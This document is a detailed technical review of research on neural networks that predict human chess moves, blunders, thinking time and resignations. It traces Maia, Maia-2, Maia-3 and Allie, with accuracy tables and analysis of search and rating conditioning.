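Search made Maia worse at predicting human moves, even though engines owe much of their strength to it and people also calculate ahead. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave Maia a short tree search in their 2020 tests, with ten explorations of possible continuations, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. More explorations made no further difference. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore advise users on their code page to switch search off. Including the game's recent moves in the input raised accuracy by about 3 points.

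Later work showed that the loss depended on how the search was set up. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) used three of the same Maia networks with a search of 50 explorations. At each step, this kind of search explores the move with the highest total of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus grows with the probability the human-trained policy gives the move and shrinks as the search explores the move more. A constant, c, multiplies the bonus, so a large c keeps the search close to the human policy, and a small c makes it rely more on its own estimates of which moves win.

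| Network and players | No search | Best setting | Smallest c tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% (c = 5) | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% (c = 5) | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% (c = 2) | 52.4% |

With the smallest c that Jacob and colleagues tested, 0.5, search lowered accuracy for all three networks. With better settings it raised accuracy a little, and the gain was largest for the strongest players. They note that this fits the idea that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. For players rated 1100, the best search added only 0.2 points, barely more than the margin of error, so a single pass through the network captures nearly everything that this kind of search could add at that level. These players may still calculate in ways that the search does not imitate, and the network may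 have learned the usual results of their calculations.

### Predicting whether a blunder is coming

Maia predicts which move a person will play. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained separate networks to predict whether the person's next move would be a blunder. As before, a blunder is a move that lowers the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. From a level position, this corresponds to a loss of about 1.7 pawns, according to McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues. On the Lichess curve described earlier, the same loss would lower winning chances by about 15 points, because that curve comes from stronger players, who convert an advantage more reliably.

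For this task the researchers needed games that already included Stockfish's evaluations, about 10% of the games on Lichess. They again removed fast games and moves made with under 30 seconds left. The training data, from April 2017 to September 2019, contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test data, from October 2019, had 9 million of each, so random guessing would be right half the time.

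The researchers tested three kinds of models, each with two sets of inputs. The first set contained only the board. The second added both players' ratings, the percentage of time each had left, and the engine's score for the position. The simplest model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and was the most accurate of several standard methods they tried. The others were an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers and a convolutional network similar to Maia's.

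| Model | Board only | Board, ratings, clocks and engine score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Convolutional network | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The random forest was trained on only about 3 million moves, so its lower accuracy may be partly due to having less data. Given only the board, the convolutional network correctly predicted more than two-thirds of the time whether a person was about to blunder. The position itself therefore says a good deal about the risk of error, as Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan had found in solved endgames.

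The extra inputs raised the convolutional network's accuracy by 4 points, but not all of that gain came from ratings and clocks. The engine score alone helps because of how blunders are defined. A player whose winning chances are already below 10% can't lose the 10 points that make a move a blunder. The researchers did not report results for ratings and clocks without the engine score. Their filter also removed the moves for which the clock probably matters most. In the earlier study of three-minute games, the blunder rate rose steeply only when players had less than about ten seconds left.

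The share of the network's warnings that would be right in a real game depends on how common blunders are, and it can be lower than the 71.7% accuracy on balanced data. Suppose the network is equally accurate for blunders and other moves. If 35% of moves are blunders, roughly the share that McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues report for their players with the same 10-point threshold, about 58% of the warnings would be correct. If only 10% are blunders, the figure falls to 22%.

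Maia could in principle estimate the chance of a blunder, since an engine can identify all the blunders in a position and Maia's probabilities for those moves can be added up. The researchers tried predicting blunders with their move-prediction networks, but the specialised networks did far better. This suggests that Maia's probabilities for bad moves were less reliable than its success at predicting particular blunders might imply.

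#### Positions where many people err

In another test, the researchers used positions that had occurred more than ten times, so they could see whether a blunder was typical or unusual. The networks had to predict whether more than 10% of the players who reached a position had blundered in it. The networks received the position but no information about the players or their clocks.

The researchers trained the networks on 1.06 million positions and tested them on about 119,000, half of which were above the 10% threshold. An ordinary neural network was right 69.5% of the time, a convolutional network 75.3%, and a larger convolutional network 76.9%. The researchers suggest that this task is easier than predicting individual blunders because grouping many decisions reduces noise. A network can learn that many players will go wrong in a risky position even though it can't predict which ones.

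Some noise remains because many labels are based on few games. Suppose 5% of players would blunder in a position that has occurred 11 times. Two blunders are enough to put the position above the threshold, and this would happen by chance about 10% of the time. Even a model that predicted the underlying rate perfectly would get those cases wrong.

The test also includes almost no middlegames, because exact positions recur mainly in openings and endgames. In openings especially, many players may have learned the same faulty move or fallen for the same well-known trap. The results are good evidence that some positions predictably cause errors, but they don't show that this is true of middlegames.

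### The half that Maia misses

Maia gets nearly half of all moves wrong. Perfect prediction is impossible because, as Maia Chess notes, people with the same rating have different styles. But that doesn't tell us how many of the missed moves are unpredictable. Maia-3 is more accurate, so at least some of them were predictable. Personal habit explains part of the remainder, since networks trained further on one player's games predict that player better.

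A model could also match half of people's moves and still play unlike a person the rest of the time. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known human biases in Maia's choices during games in which Maia and Leela formed a team against Stockfish. Each turn, the team played one of their two recommendations, picked at random. Compared with Leela, Maia favoured captures and checks, as people are known to do, and was less likely to move pieces along the edges of the board. However, it didn't avoid backward moves, which people often overlook. The study concludes that most of the biases it examined appear in Maia's play. Because it compared Maia with an engine and not with people in the same positions, it can show the direction of a bias but not whether the bias is as strong in Maia as in people.

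Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that each Maia network plays better than the people whose games it trained on, because always choosing the most likely move averages out individual mistakes.

The filters are a more serious limitation for the study of error. Excluding bullet games and moves made with under 30 seconds left makes the data cleaner, but it also removes many of the situations in which people make the most mistakes. In a three-minute game, 30 seconds is a sixth of the starting time, and players may spend much of the endgame with less than that. Because the researchers cut the rest of a training game once either player fell below 30 seconds, Maia probably learned less from the endgames of fast games than from their earlier phases.

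They used the filter because they thought hurried players might move at random. That turned out to be largely wrong, since the clock-aware model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* correctly predicts 59% of moves made with less than 5% of the starting time left. The 2020 results therefore describe how people err when they have at least some time to think, and may not hold when they don't.

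## Maia-2 and Maia-3: one model for every level of skill

The nine Maia networks of 2020 were trained separately, so nothing kept their predictions consistent as the rating rose. Tang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a position in which one move gives immediate checkmate. Maia 1100 predicts that move, but Maia 1700, trained on games between much stronger players, predicts another. People are unlikely to lose the ability to see a checkmate as they improve, so the reversal probably comes from training. Each network learned from different games, and where two moves are almost equally popular, small differences in training can decide which one a network predicts.

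These reversals hardly affect average accuracy, but they make the nine networks a poor tool for studying how a particular mistake changes with skill, because a difference between two networks may come from their training rather than from the players. Maia-2, which Tang and colleagues released in 2024, replaces the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input.

### How the ratings enter Maia-2

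Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories: below 1100, nine bands of 100 points, and 2000 or above. The network learns a separate list of 128 numbers for each category. Tang and colleagues preferred categories to a plain number because players' choices do not change in proportion to their ratings.

The position first passes through 12 blocks of convolutional layers, twice as many as in Maia. They produce eight 8 × 8 grids, each of which can hold a different kind of information about the board. A step called attention then determines how much each grid draws on the others. The network computes a query vector q and a key vector k for every grid, and the weight that grid i gives to grid j is proportional to

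e^(q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. In ordinary attention, the queries depend only on the position. Maia-2 adds a term that depends on the ratings:

q = q(position) + W × (player's list, opponent's list)

W is a table of learned weights that turns the two lists into a vector of the same length as q. The researchers call this skill-aware attention. The convolutional layers never receive the ratings, so they produce the same description of the board for a beginner and an expert. The ratings change only how Maia-2 combines the parts of that description. Accuracy fell by one percentage point when Tang and colleagues instead attached the two lists directly to the description of the board.

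A player's own rating affects the predictions much more than the opponent's. Changing only the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with up to 6% for the opponent's rating. Tang and colleagues suggest that people may play more aggressively against weaker opponents, but they did not examine whether the moves that changed were riskier.

### Training data and accuracy

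Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million rapid games containing 9.1 billion positions. They used a single speed because Lichess rates each speed separately, and a player rated 1800 in rapid is considerably weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz. The 2020 networks had been trained on a mix of the two. According to the paper, the games date from January 2013 to November 2023, but the researchers kept only games with clock readings, which Lichess has published since April 2017. The training range in their released code starts in May 2018.

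Most games on Lichess are between players of similar strength. To give the network enough examples of uneven games, the researchers split the archive into batches of 20,000 games and took at most 20 games of each rating pairing from each batch. The resulting sample still had only about 228,000 games between players rated below 1100 and players rated 2000 or above, compared with 4.7 million for each pairing within the same rating range.

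The table shows move-matching accuracy on games from December 2019, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

| Players' rating | Positions | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 56,812 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600–1999 | 41,747 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| 2000 and above | 8,181 | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of the three groups | – | 48.8% | 51.4% | 51.3% | 53.3% |

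Maia-2 beats Maia 1500, the best single older network, by almost two points on average. Its lead is smaller when the older network is chosen to suit the player, as anyone using those networks would do. Against the best of the three older networks in each group, Maia-2 leads by 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7 points, and the last figure is based on few positions.

Tang and colleagues also trained a version of Maia-2 on the data that had been available to Maia, which averaged 52.7%. They therefore attribute 73% of the improvement over Maia 1500 to the new design and 27% to the additional data. The two causes are not fully separate, because the new design could also be trained on games between players of unequal rating, which could not be used for the 2020 networks.

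For the study of error, a model's probabilities matter more than its top choices. Maia-2 usually assigned a higher probability than Maia 1900 to the move a person had played, and its advantage was larger for blunders than for the best moves. Blunders were defined as moves that lowered the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. Some of this advantage was to be expected, since Maia 1900 had learned only from players rated in the 1900s and the test included much weaker ones.

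### Testing for coherence

Tang and colleagues applied two tests to 100,000 positions to see whether a model's predictions change sensibly with rating. A position is monotonic for a model if the predicted probability of the correct move, meaning the engine's best move, rises with every step up in rating. A position is transitional if the model predicts a worse move at the lower ratings, then switches to the correct move and predicts it at every higher rating.

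| Players' rating | Monotonic, Maia | Monotonic, Maia-2 | Transitional, Maia | Transitional, Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 1.6% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 22.6% |
| 1600–1999 | 1.4% | 28.5% | 18.1% | 23.4% |
| 2000 and above | 1.1% | 26.4% | 20.5% | 21.7% |

The monotonic test is very strict, since a single tiny dip is enough to fail it. If the nine Maia networks' probabilities were in random order, only about one position in 363,000 would pass, so even a 1% pass rate shows that the networks had learned something about skill. Not every position should pass, because players at all levels find an obvious recapture, and in some of the solved endgames discussed earlier, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Tang and colleagues deliberately did not force the correct move's probability to rise with rating, so that the model could learn such exceptions.

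A single network's predictions tend to vary smoothly when only a small input changes, whatever people do, so the smoothness of Maia-2's predictions doesn't show that they are right. Its greater accuracy does support them, as does a comparison with the older networks. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, Maia networks trained only 200 rating points apart disagreed on 21% to 23% of positions. Maia-2 changes its prediction about that often when the player's rating moves across the model's entire range. The test positions were different, but much of the disagreement among the 2020 networks was probably noise from training.

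### Which errors fade, and when

In the checkmate position, Maia-2's probability for the mating move rises steadily from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, so the position is monotonic. It is also transitional, because the mate is the most probable move from 1500 upwards. Even at 1900, moves that miss the mate have a combined probability of 0.55. Tang and colleagues do not compare these probabilities with how often players at each level found the mate.

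Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected 1.15 million such positions in *Playing Dumb*. They ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. They kept the positions in which the model predicts a blunder at the lowest setting and the engine's best move from some higher rating onwards.

They then looked for specific features that the best move deals with and the weak move does not, such as a piece with more attackers than defenders. The table gives the share of positions in which Maia-2 already predicts the best move, averaged over 71 such features.

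| Rating given to Maia-2 | Predicts the best move |
|---|---|
| Below 1100 | 0% (by selection) |
| 1100–1199 | 29% |
| 1200–1399 | 44% |
| 1400–1599 | 62% |
| 1600–1799 | 78% |
| 1800–1999 | 89% |
| 2000 and above | 100% (by selection) |

Jiao and colleagues report a combined accuracy of 14.4% for the two settings below 1200. Since the lowest setting is always wrong, the next one must be right about 29% of the time. In this collection, more than a quarter of the errors stop being the most likely move at the first step up in rating, and about one in ten remain so until a rating in the 1800s or higher. On average, the best move becomes the most likely one at a rating of around 1400 to 1500.

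The kind of feature explains little of why some errors fade at lower ratings than others. The average changeover point had a standard deviation of only about 50 rating points across features. However, most of the features the researchers defined are threats to a piece on one particular square, so many are similar, and all of them are visible on the current board. Errors in planning several moves ahead, or in judging a position's long-term prospects, may fade at quite different ratings.

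The collection can't show how many errors players never outgrow, because the researchers kept only positions that Maia-2 gets right at its highest setting. Over three-quarters of positions in Tang and colleagues' test were not transitional. The model gets some of these right at every level, gets some wrong at every level, and switches back and forth between right and wrong on others, but the published figures do not separate these groups. Maia-2 also puts everyone rated 2000 or above into one category, so an error that fades only among masters would look permanent.

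#### Weak predictions from a model that has the information

Jiao and colleagues tested whether Maia-2 holds less information about a position when it predicts weaker players' moves, as these curves might suggest. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read 172 features of the position from Maia-2's internal values. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between the lowest and highest rating settings. So when Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will leave a knight to be taken, its internal values usually still contain the information that the knight is in danger.

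The researchers then retrained only the model's last layer, which converts its internal values into moves, using a separate copy for each feature. In the settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when the new layer learned only from the model's values at the highest setting. The internal values at low settings already contained the information needed for the better move, and the rating setting mainly changed how the model used it.

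People may not work the same way. Computing every threat on the board before taking account of the rating would help a single network predict the moves of both experts and beginners, but a beginner who leaves a knight hanging may not have seen the attack. However, although Tang and colleagues' probes recovered simple facts, such as whether the player could capture the queen, equally well at all ratings, they recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better at high settings than at low ones.

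#### Different players, not one player learning

At each rating, Maia-2 learns from the games of whoever held that rating at the time, without information about which games belong to the same person. The players rated 1200 and those rated 1800 are largely different people, and many of those rated 1200 will never reach 1800. The training data therefore do not establish that players progress through small, consistent adjustments, which is the reason Tang and colleagues give for presenting Maia-2 as a model of how people improve.

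An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a quarter of 1200-rated players will eventually reach 1800, and 60% of them already find a certain move, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 30% of all 1200-rated players find it. If 70% of 1800-rated players find the move, the curve rises by 40 percentage points, but the players who improved gained only 10.

A smooth curve can also result from sudden learning. If each player learns a tactic in a single afternoon, but at different ratings, the share of players who know it still rises gradually. To tell sudden learning from gradual learning, researchers would have to follow the same accounts over several years, which the Lichess archive allows. They can use Maia-2's curves to help choose which mistakes to track.

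### Maia-3 and the Chessformer design

Maia-3 also uses one model for all ratings, but it has a new architecture called Chessformer. Monroe and colleagues based Chessformer on the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and a mechanism called attention updates each token using information from the others. Chessformer treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

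Each token starts as a list of 352 numbers. Twelve of them record which piece, if any, stands on the square, and 84 more record the same for the previous seven positions. The other 256 describe the two players' ratings. Instead of Maia-2's categories, Monroe and colleagues use a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000:

rating vector = (1 − r/5000) × weak + (r/5000) × strong

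For a player rated 1500, this gives 70% of the weak vector and 30% of the strong one. Nearby ratings therefore always have nearly identical vectors, which should prevent most abrupt jumps. However, the researchers do not report the coherence tests for Maia-3.

The main novelty is in how squares attend to each other. In text, nearby words usually matter most, but distance is a poor guide in chess. Opposite corners of the board are as far apart as two squares can be, yet a bishop can travel between them in one move. Chessformer therefore adds a second term to the usual attention score:

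score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij

The bias b_ij depends on the pair of squares and on the position as a whole. The network compresses the entire board into a short summary, which it uses to mix learned 64 × 64 templates. Monroe and colleagues call this Geometric Attention Bias. In one of their examples, the query comes from White's rook on c1. The ordinary term favours important pieces anywhere on the board, the bias favours squares a rook's move away, and together they pick out a pinned black knight on c5. In the Chessformer version of Leela, one bias pattern covers many kinds of movement early in the game but mainly king moves late in the game, when kings become active.

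The output follows the way a chess move works. Each square gets one vector as a possible origin and another as a possible destination, and the score of a move is the scaled product of the two:

z(from s to t) = origin_s · destination_t / √d

This gives 64 × 64 scores, which cover every move except pawn promotions. Those get an extra adjustment for the piece the player chooses.

Monroe and colleagues trained three models, with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and call the largest Maia-3. CSSLab's *Maia-3* offers all three for download, with separate settings for the player's and the opponent's rating. The researchers trained them on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled to represent all rating levels from below 600 to above 2600 about equally. They kept the opening moves but dropped everything after a player first had less than 30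 seconds left, so Maia-3 was not trained on moves made in time trouble.

### Accuracy since 2020

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from blitz games played in 2022. Allie's developers had assembled this test set, which leaves out opening moves and moves made in time trouble. Allie is a larger model that reads a game as a sequence of moves.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Uses earlier moves |
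|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest of the nine networks) | 92 million in total | 51.6% | No |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% | No |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% | Yes |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% | Yes |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% | Yes |
| Maia-3, smallest | 5 million | 55.4% | Yes |
| Maia-3, middle | 23 million | 56.6% | Yes |
| Maia-3, largest | 79 million | 57.1% | Yes |

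*Matilda* (2026), which introduces a system built on Maia-3, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate current predictor of human moves. The table may slightly understate how well the 2020 networks predict moves. Monroe and colleagues list those networks as using no earlier moves, but the networks' developers designed them to receive the last 12 half-moves and found that this helped.

Maia-3 is 5.1 points more accurate than Maia-2, and the researchers' other tests show roughly where the gain came from. A 5-million-parameter Chessformer given only the current position scored 54.0%, so the new design and training data together added about 2 points, even in a much smaller network. Including the previous seven positions added another 1.4 points, and enlarging the network to 79 million parameters added a further 1.7. Using 31 previous positions instead of seven did not improve accuracy.

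### How much is left to predict

From 2020 to 2026, the best Maia model's accuracy on this test set rose by 5.5 points, which reduced the share of moves it failed to predict from 48.4% to 42.9%, or by about a ninth. Gains from increasing model size alone are shrinking. Going from 5 to 23 million parameters added 1.2 points of accuracy, and going from 23 to 79 million added only 0.5.

Monroe and colleagues think that prediction accuracy for weak and intermediate players is already close to a ceiling, at around 50%. They argue that weaker players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so a better model couldn't remove most of the remaining uncertainty. They think strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn, so better models still help. The team's results fit this account. A larger network improved predictions several times more for strong players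 than for weak ones, and for very strong play Maia-3 beat the previous best model without search by up to 5 points.

If making a model larger barely improves its accuracy, that is only weak evidence that human moves can't be predicted much better. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that a much larger version of Maia was only slightly more accurate, but different designs and inputs have since raised accuracy by several percentage points.

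Including a game's earlier moves can raise the ceiling on prediction accuracy, and it helped most for weaker players, whose moves are supposedly the most inherently uncertain. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the earlier moves reveal something about the player. If so, some of what looked like randomness was missing information. *Otter* (2026) reports a larger effect in another model, whose accuracy rose from 47.6% with the position alone to 55.2% with the game's history and the clock. That model was less accurate than Maia-2 to begin with, so it may have had more room to improve.

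Researchers can't find the ceiling from a model's own confidence either. If the model's probabilities are accurate on average, the average probability of its top choice equals its accuracy, whether or not it has missed patterns that a better model would find. Middlegame positions rarely recur in real games, but researchers could measure the ceiling directly by showing a sample of them to several hundred people of similar rating and recording how often they choose the same move. That would give the ceiling for a model that knows only the position and the rating, though people may choose differently in a study than in a game.

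Maia-3's accuracy drops for players rated above about 2600, though it should keep rising with rating if stronger players are more consistent. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether these players are harder to predict or the model has not yet learned how they choose moves.

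## Allie, 2025: predicting thinking time and resignation as well as moves

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, by Yiming Zhang and four colleagues, describes Allie, a model that predicts which move a human player will make, how long they will think and when they will resign. The researchers published it in 2025, before Maia-3, and tested it on recorded games and in thousands of live games against people on Lichess.

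### A game as a sequence of tokens

A language model learns to continue a text by predicting the next token, and Allie learns to continue a chess game in the same way. Its vocabulary contains 1,968 possible moves, each written as a starting square and a destination. A game between players rated 1753 and 1830, with three minutes each and a two-second increment, begins like this:

1753, 1830, 3+2, e2e4, c7c5, g1f3, …

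Allie receives the moves played so far rather than a diagram of the board, so it has to learn from examples how the pieces move and how to track their positions. In human games, its most probable move was legal practically every time. In games made of random legal moves, which lead to positions unlike any in its training, its most probable move was legal 99.9% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when the king was in check.

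The two rating tokens, like Maia-3's rating vectors, are mixtures of a weak vector and a strong vector, but here those vectors stand for ratings of 500 and 3000. If every rating had its own token, there would have been too few games for each, and the network would have had to learn that 1500 and 1505 are almost the same.

The sequence includes the time control but no clock readings. Allie's predictions therefore can't reflect whether a player has two minutes or five seconds left, except through indirect evidence such as the number of moves already played. Later models, such as the one in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, also use the running clock to predict moves.

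### Outputs and training

Allie is a transformer with 355 million parameters. The researchers started from the weights of GPT-2 medium, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained new vectors for the chess tokens. At each point in a game, the network has three outputs:

- a probability for every possible next move, with resignation as one more option
- the number of seconds a person would spend on the move
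- the expected result, from −1 if Black wins to 1 if White wins

Training minimises the sum of three errors for every move:

−log p(move played) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)²

The three terms have equal weight, after the researchers rescale the thinking times to a variance of 1.

The games are Lichess blitz games from 2022. Weaker players' games made up most of them, so the researchers dropped some until each band of 100 rating points had roughly the same number. This left 91 million games (6.6 billion tokens) for training, and the researchers set aside another 18,000 games for testing. The model was trained on about 40 passes through the training games, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors.

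### Predicting moves

On the blitz test set described earlier, Allie predicted 55.7% of the moves, compared with 51.6% for the nearest 2020 Maia network and 53.7% for GPT-3.5. Allie is much larger than the 2020 Maia networks, but size explains only part of its lead. A version with 124 million parameters scored 1.2 points lower, which would still put it almost three points ahead of Maia. The lead was smaller for castling (1.0 points) and pawn promotion (1.8 points), so Allie's advantage comes mainly from ordinary moves.

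The comparison with GPT-3.5 is less even. The prompt printed in the paper labels the game as Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. If the researchers used the same heading for every game, GPT-3.5 received misleading information about nearly all the players, while Allie received their real ratings.

Doubling Allie's size raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, and halving the training data lowered it by 1.0. The researchers concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit on their model. Later results suggest that the design also mattered, since even the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 model beat Allie on this test. However, Monroe and colleagues also trained that model on games from a longer period.

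### Predicting thinking time and resignation

Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the times people actually took, so the predictions account for about half of the variation. The researchers found no earlier chess program to compare this with, and they did not test a simple predictor that used only the time control and the move number. It is therefore unclear how much of the correlation comes from information about the position, since some could come from general habits, such as playing faster when the game allows less time.

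Allie tended to underestimate how long people thought. The researchers attribute this to people playing most blitz moves in under five seconds, which makes a cautious prediction a short one. Training the model to minimise squared error also distorts its predictions. The average time minimises that error, so a model that can't tell which moves will take long predicts too short a time for those and too long a time for the quick ones. Suppose people play nine out of ten moves in some kind of position in one second and think for 21 seconds about the tenth. The best single prediction is three seconds, which is two seconds too long for the quick moves and 18 seconds too short for the slow one.

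Allie also predicts thinking time from the earlier moves alone. In a given position, its prediction is therefore the same whether the person recaptures automatically or sacrifices their queen, though a person would probably need much longer to decide on the sacrifice.

Allie resigns when it assigns resignation a higher probability than any legal move and its expected result is below −0.9 from its own side, which corresponds to an expected score under 5%. By this rule, it resigned in 86.4% of the positions in which the human resigned and in 0.1% of the others. Even a rate of 0.1% can matter, because a game has many moves and at most one resignation. If each game had 50 decisions and half of all games ended in resignation, Allie would resign correctly about 43 times and wrongly about five times in 100 games, so about nine in ten of its resignations would match a person's. Some of the wrong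 ones might come only a move or two before the human resigned.

### Predicting who will win

Allie learns to predict results only from how games between people ended, without engine scores. It can therefore learn which advantages people convert into wins. The researchers compared it with Stockfish on games that one side won, and the table shows how often each correctly predicted the winner.

| Stage of the game | Stockfish, ratings within 10 points | Allie, ratings within 10 points | Stockfish, ratings over 100 apart | Allie, ratings over 100 apart |
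|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 50.4% | 55.2% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Middlegame | 62.9% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| Endgame | 73.9% | 74.3% | 82.5% | 83.7% |

Most of Allie's advantage in predicting the results of uneven games comes from using the players' ratings, which Stockfish doesn't use. When the ratings were nearly equal, Allie still did slightly better, which suggests that it had learned something about which positions people find difficult. In one opening, Black had a knight for two pawns but could no longer castle. Stockfish gave Black a 77% chance of winning, while Allie gave White 79%. Black made a mistake and lost within five moves.

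Allie gave Black a 75% chance in an endgame in which White had an extra queen. The researchers think it did so because the earlier moves, which included a blundered rook, suggested that White was short of time. That is a guess, since the input contains no clock readings. Allie also made plain errors, such as favouring Black in a middlegame that White won with a queen sacrifice. The researchers picked these individual positions because the two programs disagreed, so the examples show how the programs differ but not which one is usually right.

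### More search where people think longer

The researchers also gave Allie the kind of tree search that Jacob and colleagues had tried with Maia, using Allie's own predicted results to judge the continuations. In symbols, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, p(a) is the probability that the human-trained policy gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries from that position.

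An ordinary search of this kind explores the same number of lines on every turn. Allie's adaptive search varies the number with the predicted thinking time t:

N = ⌊k × t⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and the researchers chose the constant k so that the average position gets 50 explorations. If the average predicted time were four seconds, k would be 12.5, and Allie would run 12 explorations when the predicted time is one second and 150 when it is twelve seconds.

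#### Staying close to the human policy

A search that only looked for good results would drift away from human play. Jacob and colleagues treated the problem as a trade-off between playing well and playing like a person. Athul Paul Jacob later worked on Allie too, and its developers state the trade-off like this:

choose the policy π that maximises Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × D(π ∥ p)

The first term is the expected result. The second is a penalty for leaving the human policy p, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

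D(π ∥ p) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / p(a))

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it becomes large when π often chooses moves that people hardly ever play. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the values Q(a) are fixed, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to p(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

The search therefore starts from the human probabilities and raises the probabilities of moves with good results. The table applies the formula to an invented position with three moves.

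| Move | Expected result | Human policy | With λ = 0.5 | With λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| B | 0.2 | 39% | 48% | 72% |
| C | 0.4 | 1% | 2% | 14% |

With the stronger penalty, B becomes about as likely as A. C is the best move, but it remains rare because people almost never play it. With the weaker penalty, the policy stops playing the most popular human move, and C becomes a realistic choice.

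Jacob and colleagues used this penalty directly in the board game Diplomacy. For chess and Go, they relied on a 2020 result by Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues, who showed that ordinary tree search approximates a similar trade-off. Search produced large gains in strength as well as the small gains in accuracy described earlier. Over 1,000 games per setting, some versions with search won more than 90% of games against the same network without it, and also predicted human moves better than that network did. Search helped most when a Maia network predicted players rated above its own training band, as if it changed the network's play in the same direction that improvement changes a person's.

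In ordinary tree search, λ is roughly proportional to c/√N, so a longer search gives less weight to the human policy. With 200 explorations instead of 50, the penalty for departing from that policy would be half as strong. Allie's developers therefore increase c in proportion to √N, which keeps λ the same regardless of search length.

#### What the search added

Search raised Allie's accuracy in predicting human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and adaptive search did no better than a fixed 50 explorations. The gain came from predicting the moves of players rated 2300 and above, which agrees with Jacob and colleagues' finding that search helps most in predicting strong players.

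The developers justify the adaptive rule by arguing that people reason more deeply when they think for longer. The studies of amateurs and professionals described earlier found that people's slower moves were often worse, probably because people slow down when they are unsure. Both ideas support searching more when the predicted time is long, since a long predicted time marks a position as difficult whether or not thinking helps people solve it. The developers did not compare their rule with one based on another sign of difficulty, such as how evenly Allie spreads its probabilities among the moves.

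### Live games on Lichess

In May 2024 one of the developers invited players to try Allie in a post that called it a bot and was listed among Lichess' *Chess bot posts*. Over several weeks, 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against five systems: the nearest Maia network and four versions of Allie. The first version used no search, chose moves at random according to its probabilities, and had its rating set to match the opponent's. The second was set to 2500 and always played its most probable move. The other two added search to the first version, one fixed and the other adaptive.

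A system that matches its opponents' strength should score 50% against them at every level. The researchers sorted the games by the human's rating into groups 200 points wide, then used FIDE's method to calculate the system's performance rating in each group. This is the opponents' average rating plus an amount that depends on the score. A score of 50% adds nothing, and 75% adds 193 points. The gap for a group is the absolute difference between the system's performance rating and the humans' average rating:

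gap = |system's performance rating − opponents' average rating|

| System | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against players rated about 1100 | Performance against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, most probable move at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
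| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Adaptive search matched opponents' strength most closely overall, with an average gap of 49 Elo points. It helped most against players rated above 2400, where Allie scored only 11% without search but was competitive with adaptive search. Against players rated about 1100, search made Allie somewhat too strong, and the version without search was the better match.

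Part of each gap is chance. If the games had been spread evenly over the five systems and eight rating groups, each combination would have had about 190 games, and even a perfectly matched system would typically have missed its opponents' rating by about 20 points. An average gap of 49 is therefore quite small, but the games were probably not spread evenly, and results for the strongest players may be based on fewer games. These are also Lichess blitz ratings, so a performance of 2528 doesn't mean Allie would play like a grandmaster in a slow tournament.

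#### Why offline accuracy missed the difference

Move-matching accuracy would hardly have predicted these results. Fixed and adaptive search were equally accurate, but their performance ratings against the strongest players were 210 points apart. Allie without search was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than with adaptive search, but its performance rating was almost 400 points lower.

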